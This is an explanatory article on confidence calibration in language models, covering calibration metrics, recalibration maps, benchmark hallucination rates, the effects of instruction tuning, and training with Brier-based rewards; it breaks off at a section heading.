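# Confidence calibration in language models: updating in use, learning from corrections and remembering errors

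## What confidence and calibration mean, and how they are measured

A language model can give each of its answers a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that answer is to be right. This number is the model's *confidence*. The model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives sixty answers with 90% confidence and gets forty-five of them right. The model is *overconfident*, because only 75% of those answers are correct, and a reader who trusted the 90% would have expected six errors instead of fifteen.

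In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events. Forecasts it made with 93% stated confidence came true 70% of the time, and those made with 75% came true only 44% of the time.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets 30% of a hard exam right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but still bad at the exam. A model can also make fewer errors without its confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are wrong. These two improvements are easy to confuse because some of the common measures respond to both.

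People can use a model's confidence number to choose which answers to check by hand, and a system can use it to decide when to decline a question or pass it to a person. Meteorologists developed several of the measures to grade weather forecasts, and Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied such measures to image and text classifiers. An old five-layer image network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer one was more accurate but much too confident. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, then tested large language models, and several of the methods below come from that work.

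### Where the number comes from

Researchers read a language model's confidence from at least five places, and the readings often disagree.

The most direct measure is the probability of the answer's own text. A model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. But this measures the probability of a particular wording rather than the probability that the answer is correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. "Concave" scored 0.82, but "Concave lens", which is the same answer, scored 0.59. The wrong answer, "Convex", also scored 0.59.

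An answer's token score also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four question sets. The mean token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The score also ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well with the original prompt, but barely did so with the bare question.

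P(True) measures confidence with a second prompt. Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigns to the token "True" is its confidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) does the same with "yes". Because a single token expresses the judgement, the probability is no longer split among paraphrases of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models are biased towards rating their own samples as plausible. Showing the model several of its alternative answers before it judged one of them improved the result.

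Any chatbot user can get a model's verbalised confidence by asking for a percentage, without access to the model's probabilities. However, this measure is fragile. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points. If the replies reflected one stable quantity, the formats should rank the questions similarly. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, all below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer would lose points. These models have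 at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest current models.

Agreement among repeated answers measures confidence without asking the model about itself. If seven of ten sampled answers to the same question are equivalent, the confidence is 0.7. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

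Finally, a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict whether an answer is correct. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, but training it requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked correct or incorrect. A probe can also rely on surface features of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and on factual questions the probes could do so from the first few layers. In nine of eleven cases, however, the probe at that depth did no better than a classifier that used only which words appeared in the question.

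### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite set of answers can settle this exactly, because few answers share any one value of $c$. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

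$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of those that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence.

Let the model from the opening answer forty more questions, all at 60%, and get twenty-four right. It now has a hundred answers, of which sixty-nine are right. The sixty at 90% are off by 15 points and the forty at 60% are exactly on target, so

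$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.09.$$

Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In this example it is 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09, the same as the ECE, because all the error is overconfidence. If thirty-three of the forty answers given at 60% confidence had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78. Overconfidence would then be zero, but the ECE would double to 0.18.

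ECE depends on how the bins are chosen, and studies choose them differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Michael and colleagues add a separate bin for a confidence of exactly 1. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the same probe on the same 842 questions had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

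Chance also raises the ECE, because deviations in either direction count as error. Suppose a model states 75% confidence on sixty answers and 60% on forty, and these are exactly its true success rates. Its ECE on the hundred answers would still average about 0.05, so small differences in ECE on small test sets mean very little.

### Scoring each answer

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

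$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the example, each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over the hundred answers is 22.2, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.222. Replacing every 90% with 75%, without changing the answers, lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.2085. The Brier score can reach 0 only if every right answer gets 100% and every wrong one gets 0%.

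What recommends the Brier score is that exaggeration does not pay. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $c$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. A scoring rule whose expected score is best at the true probability is *proper*, and *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. The log loss, which charges $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is strictly proper too. Its charge for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1.

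Many scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference $|c - y|$ instead of its square, a model whose answers are right 75% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.375 for stating 75% confidence and only 0.25 for stating 100%. Training on that rule teaches the model to overstate its confidence. Developers who use reinforcement learning to improve confidence estimates therefore tend to build the reward from a proper rule, often the Brier score.

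### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Someone who has time to check only forty of a hundred answers mostly needs the confidence scores to rank wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

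The hundred answers form 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and the two tie in 1,059, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. This ranking is weak but has some use. Checking the forty answers with 60% confidence would find sixteen errors, while checking forty answers picked at random would find about twelve.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Lowering 90% to 75% leaves it at 0.58, because 75% is still above 60%. More generally, Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no strictly increasing map of the confidences can change AUROC. Recalibrating with such a map therefore cannot improve the choice of which answers to check first.

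### The model that always says 69%

If the model instead put 69% on all hundred answers, its ECE would be 0, because its accuracy is also 69%. Every pair would be a tie, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The table compares this with the two versions above and with an imaginary model that ranks perfectly but puts 99% on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones. The answers are the same in every row.

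| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on sixty, 60% on forty | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 75% on sixty, 60% on forty | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |
| 69% on all | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 99% on right answers, 98% on wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.298 | 1 |

The constant 69% confidence ties for the best ECE. It also has a better Brier score than the original model (0.2139 versus 0.222), even though the original's confidence scores, unlike a constant, help identify some of the errors. The model with the worst ECE and Brier score would let a checker find all thirty-one errors, but only if the checker knew to set the threshold between 98% and 99%.

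A decomposition from the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the Brier score gets its verdict. For answers in groups of equal confidence,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a low value is good. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. For the original model the sum is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. The constant 69% has zero for both reliability and resolution, so its sum is 0.2139. The original model does worse because its overconfidence adds 0.0135 to the sum, while its resolution subtracts only 0.0054.

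In real data, verbalised confidence can behave much like the constant 69%. On those 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.50. In the forecasting model, by contrast, verbalised confidence and a probe on the model's activations ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76 each, but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated numbers and 0.044 for the probe.

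ECE can fall during training without the model's confidence becoming more informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Higher accuracy alone can produce this effect. If a model puts 90% on every answer and its accuracy climbs from 69% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.21 to 0.10, but its confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Showing that a model's confidence has improved therefore requires reporting at least accuracy, a calibration measure and a ranking measure, and ideally a proper score as well.

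### One answer, or the question as a whole

Most language models sample their text with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The chance that a given answer is right therefore differs from the chance that the model gets the question right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *response calibration* for how well confidence matches the correctness of one sampled answer, and *capability calibration* for how well it matches the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu$. This is the share of right answers the model would give if the question were repeated endlessly.

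For a confidence $s$ on one question, the Brier cost is $(s - y)^2$ in response calibration and $(s - \mu)^2$ in capability calibration. Averaged over the model's possible answers, the two are linked by the same algebra that makes the Brier score proper:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - y)^2\bigr] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu).$$

The last term is the variance in correctness from one run to the next. Suppose the model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten. A confidence of 0.7 then has no capability error, but its mean squared error on single answers is 0.21. A confidence based on the particular answer could reduce that error by being higher when the answer is right and lower when it is wrong.

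Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, make a related distinction for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Before the working starts, only the question is available, so the sensible target for confidence is the success rate over many attempts. Afterwards, the target is whether the specific solution is right. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to predict this success rate before answering, and called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new kinds of task, P(IK) still partly ranked questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but it was poorly calibrated.

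The choice matters when a system can try a question several times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $\mu$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-\mu)^k$. A model with $\mu = 0.3$ therefore has a 76% chance in four attempts. Someone who sees only one wrong answer and assumes the model's success rate is zero would predict zero for any $k$. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with Qwen3-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems. The mean squared error of predictions based on the true verdict on a single answer rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for sixty-four. Over the same range, the error of a probe trained on expected accuracy fell from 0.047 to 0.013.

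Capability confidence is useful for decisions made before any answer exists, such as which model should get a question, while a person reading one particular answer needs response confidence.

### Fitting a correction once

If a model is consistently right about 75% of the time when its confidence is 90%, recalibration is a simple way to correct the confidence without changing the answers. It learns a map from raw to corrected confidence on a set of answers already marked right or wrong, then applies that map to new answers.

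Platt scaling uses a map with two parameters. It converts the raw confidence $c$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, stretches and shifts them, and converts back:

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Fitting means choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss on the known verdicts. Temperature scaling keeps only the stretch, $q = \sigma(z/T)$. A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%.

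On the hundred answers, a temperature of exactly 2 turns 90% into 75%, but it also turns 60%, which was correct, into 55%. A single parameter cannot correct the first level without changing the second, so fitting the temperature on log loss gives a compromise of about 1.94. Platt scaling, with $a \approx 0.39$ and $b \approx 0.25$, gets both levels right. With real data, temperature scaling is often good enough, and it is less likely to fit noise because it has fewer parameters. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling alone. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature also corrected much of the miscalibration in language models trained on human feedback.

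All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the answers used for fitting and the answers met later come from the same distribution. When they don't, the change is called distribution shift. If the model moves to new work where fifty-four of its sixty answers at 90% are right, its raw confidence is exactly right, but the old map still cuts it to 75%, and the ECE is 0.09 again. If the new work is harder and only thirty of the sixty are right, the corrected 75% is still 25 points too high.

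A map becomes inaccurate when the share of correct answers at a given raw confidence changes. A change in the mix of questions doesn't necessarily have this effect. If only thirty answers come at 90% confidence and seventy at 60%, with the success rate at each level unchanged, accuracy falls from 69% to 64.5% but the old map remains exact. A drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a map is out of date. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two target domains that have identical confidences and the same accuracy gap from the original domain. The same map has a calibration error of 0 in one and 1/2 in the other.

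Another test measured transfer in language models judging other models' answers, across eight kinds of task. Platt maps fitted on one task and used on another had a harm rate (the share of transfers the map made worse) of 0.34. Temperature scaling fitted on just sixteen verdicts from the new task had a rate of 0.09. The comparison changes both the method and the data, so it does not isolate the value of fresh verdicts, and each test used only twenty-four items.

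Other settings show the same reversal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that recalibration helped on familiar and mildly corrupted images but could worsen calibration on severely corrupted ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a calibrator built on token probabilities that did well on the kind of data it was fitted on. When it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

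A change in the type of question can make confidence scores poorly calibrated without making them worse at ranking answers. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on a broad exam of academic subjects to predict whether other models' answers were correct, then tested it on trivia questions. Its AUROC was .896, as good as that of a predictor trained on the trivia, but its ECE was .105, compared with .023 for that predictor. Recalibrating on 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to .031 and left the AUROC unchanged. This recalibration was also a single fit, so another shift could make it inaccurate unless someone keeps refitting it as new judgments of correctness come in.

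## How far current models' confidence departs from their accuracy

How much a model's confidence needs correcting depends heavily on the questions. Michael and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in eleven commercial and open models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan of analysis before seeing the results. The models reported 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions right.

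On individual tests, the gap can be much larger than those nine points, in either direction. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence but solved only 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, OpenAI's o3 averaged 76% confidence but got 98% right. In the 1970s, psychologists described the same pattern in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call it the *hard-easy effect*.

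Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which the kind of question stays the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and the age that person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess $g$ and a margin of $r$ years it is

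$$\sum_{k=g-r}^{g+r} S_k\,q_k,$$

where $S_k$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $k$ and $q_k$ is the chance of then dying at that age. With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

Part of this effect is statistical. Difficulty changes accuracy directly, while confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy and so stays closer to its own average. The overall figure of nine points therefore depends on how many hard questions the tests contained. Most of the same models would have looked underconfident on a set of easy questions.

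Five of the eleven were reasoning models, and they were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate than those of the other six, which the researchers call chat models (54.2% against 52.8%), but their average confidence was 53.5% against 66.5%, and their ECE was 0.037 against 0.150. The researchers also fitted a line to overconfidence as difficulty rose. A slope near 1 means that confidence stays about the same as difficulty rises, and a slope near 0 means that it falls along with accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

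Some of that advantage may come from memory. A second model, used as a judge, found clear use of specific life-table values in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's replies. It found such use in only one of 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, yet that model's slope was still only 0.18. Reasoning did not help in every task. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, its average confidence that they were right was 96%.

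### Willingness to guess

All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. For the leading models of late 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for a calibration error. The rate comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The rate is

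$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

Right answers don't enter into it. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the company's results page, at 79% (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

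The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for the other models with a published net score:

| Model | Right, of 100 | Wrong, of 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of replies marked right or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

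Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers overall. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess on, but it guesses on a larger share of those that remain.

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, and neither it nor the net score uses the model's stated confidence. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have a 90% chance of being right on each of fifty questions and a 60% chance on each of fifty others. If it answers them all and states those chances, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Its ECE is 0, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it attempted every question it failed. If it declines the fifty harder questions, the rate drops to 9%, but the net score also drops, from 50 to 40. A model that states 60% confidence in each of sixty answers, gets them all right and declines forty other questions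 has a hallucination rate of 0 and an ECE of 0.4.

Models that know more don't automatically abstain when they don't know an answer. When the test appeared in 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently guess less. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. A year later the best net score is 67, on a version from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Several of the strongest models still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer correctly.

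### Calibration in base models

Much of the overconfidence seems to arise after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled fifty answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured confidence as the largest group's share of the answers. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, this confidence closely matched their accuracy in nearly every test, on both trivia and mathematics. Model size, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, made little difference.

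Their explanation starts from the log loss, the proper scoring rule that pretraining minimises. Consider all the questions on which the largest group holds a share $c$ of the model's probability, and suppose that this group is right a share $a$ of the time. Now multiply the probability of every answer in the group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The average log loss changes by

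$$\ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau,$$

and the slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and the best value of $\tau$ brings the confidence down to exactly 0.6. Only when $c = a$ is there nothing to gain. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result: a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based on its confidence alone, can lower its loss. Pretraining would then fit a recalibration map along with everything else.

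The theory assumes, plausibly, that pretraining finds these adjustments. To make such an adjustment, the network has to represent how likely each final answer is before it writes the first word. That is easy for the capital of France and hard for a long calculation, so the theory predicts poor calibration when models write out their working, and the experiments found it. On grade-school mathematics, a base model's most common final answer was almost always right, but too few of the fifty samples agreed on it, so the model was underconfident.

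### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it on example replies and often on people's preferences between replies. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive training with a loss that is not proper, and the same concern applies to reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version trained only to imitate example replies, both trained with the log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was much worse calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration, rather than the assistant role itself.

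Assistants also receive their input in a chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of instruction tuning and the template by running six instruction-tuned models with and without the template on a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning alone raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The template added another 2.7 points of ECE. In the smaller Qwen3 model, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24, almost entirely because of the tuning.

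The template matters more when someone asks the model how sure it is. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, with the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was in that answer. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same measures.

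Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an *ownership bias*. They put all four options in the model's turn one after another, including ones it would never have picked, although the name suggests that the model favours answers it has chosen, as in choice-supportive bias. They varied whether the answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Some wording also differed, as the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on the method.

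The researchers propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. In the four-option test, three quarters of the answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would lower the ECE. Three further tests, including one with mathematics problems without listed options, provide better evidence. In those tests, the change reduced ECE by 6 to 18 points on average, depending on the test and the method.

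### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of hallucination to how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a mistake. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining and may score better. Developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks. If this is all right, the process favours models that guess, and will continue to do so however much the models learn.

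The arithmetic is easy to check. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$. Answering with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0, and even a wild guess raises the expected score. AA-Omniscience's net score has $\lambda = 1$, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold in a test's instructions and setting the penalty to match. A threshold of 75%, for example, needs a penalty of 3 points.

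The link from benchmarks to training is harder to establish. Developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59% among leading models that all received the same invitation to abstain. The incentive may be real, but it doesn't determine the outcome. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to a rival explanation in earlier work by Leng and others, who found that reward models (which score replies during training in place of human raters) give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right. That bias would produce overconfidence even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

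A more basic objection is that the argument explains why models guess but does little to explain the confidence they state. A model that guesses and adds "I'm 20% sure" gets the same score on an accuracy benchmark as it would without the caveat. The grading therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-4o claimed 86% confidence on puzzles it mostly failed.

Credit for abstaining can also reward a model that never answers. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among their 36 models. None of the models came close to doing this. According to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown, Artificial Analysis' main index now combines the two kinds of credit, with AA-Omniscience accuracy counting for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

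### What a single map can correct

A recalibration map fitted once can remove an error that is always the same size at a given raw confidence. The inflation from instruction tuning is partly of this kind, so Kadavath and colleagues could correct much of it with a single temperature. The ownership bias seems less suited to this correction because its size depends on the subject, even though the chat format rarely changes. For the larger Qwen3 model, moving the answer into the model's own turn raised its stated confidence by 35 percentage points on the 57-subject exam but by less than one point on grade-school mathematics.

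Michael and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99% confidence on true-or-false trivia but got 85% right. On the law school puzzles it averaged 98% confidence and got 97% right, though there were only 86 of them. No single map from confidence to accuracy can correct both results, because lowering such confidences to 85% would fix the overconfidence on trivia but make the model underconfident on the puzzles. The direction of the error can also vary within one subject. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models that wrote out their working were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition problems.

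Claude Haiku 3's confidence on LifeEval averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, while its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. Recalibrating by mapping 80% to 53% would remove the average error. But it can't add information about difficulty, so the model's confidence in its one-year guesses, which are right about one time in ten, would still be more than forty points too high.

A calibration map can go out of date even when the questions stay the same. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. After such a change, an answer that used to be right is wrong, but a map fitted on the old verdicts still assigns it the old confidence.

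## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A recalibration map corrects a model's confidence after the model has produced it. Developers can also train the model to state better-calibrated confidence, which could let it adjust its confidence to the question in ways that no map can. Whether this works depends largely on what the training rewards.

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers against the known one, and training makes the attempts with above-average reward more likely. The reward is $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the same whether the model states 20% or 100% confidence, so it doesn't push the stated confidence towards the probability that the answer is right.

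In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model should have low confidence in many answers. The trained model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

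### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $c$ after its answer and pays

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. As shown earlier, its expected value is $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$ for an answer that is right with probability $p$. A confidence reward of $1-(c-y)^2$ therefore averages $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$. This is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, $c=p$.

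One might worry that the model could do better by giving worse answers that are easier to be sure about. For the whole reward, the same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood. If the chance is 60%, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by claiming 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

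The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the averages over six other question sets, which the model had not trained on. The classifier is a second language model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
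| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Correctness training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE went up. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that ECE and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

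RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but most of the calibration gain does not come from this analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without it.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's confidences in rival answers to such a question often added up to more than 100%.

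### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

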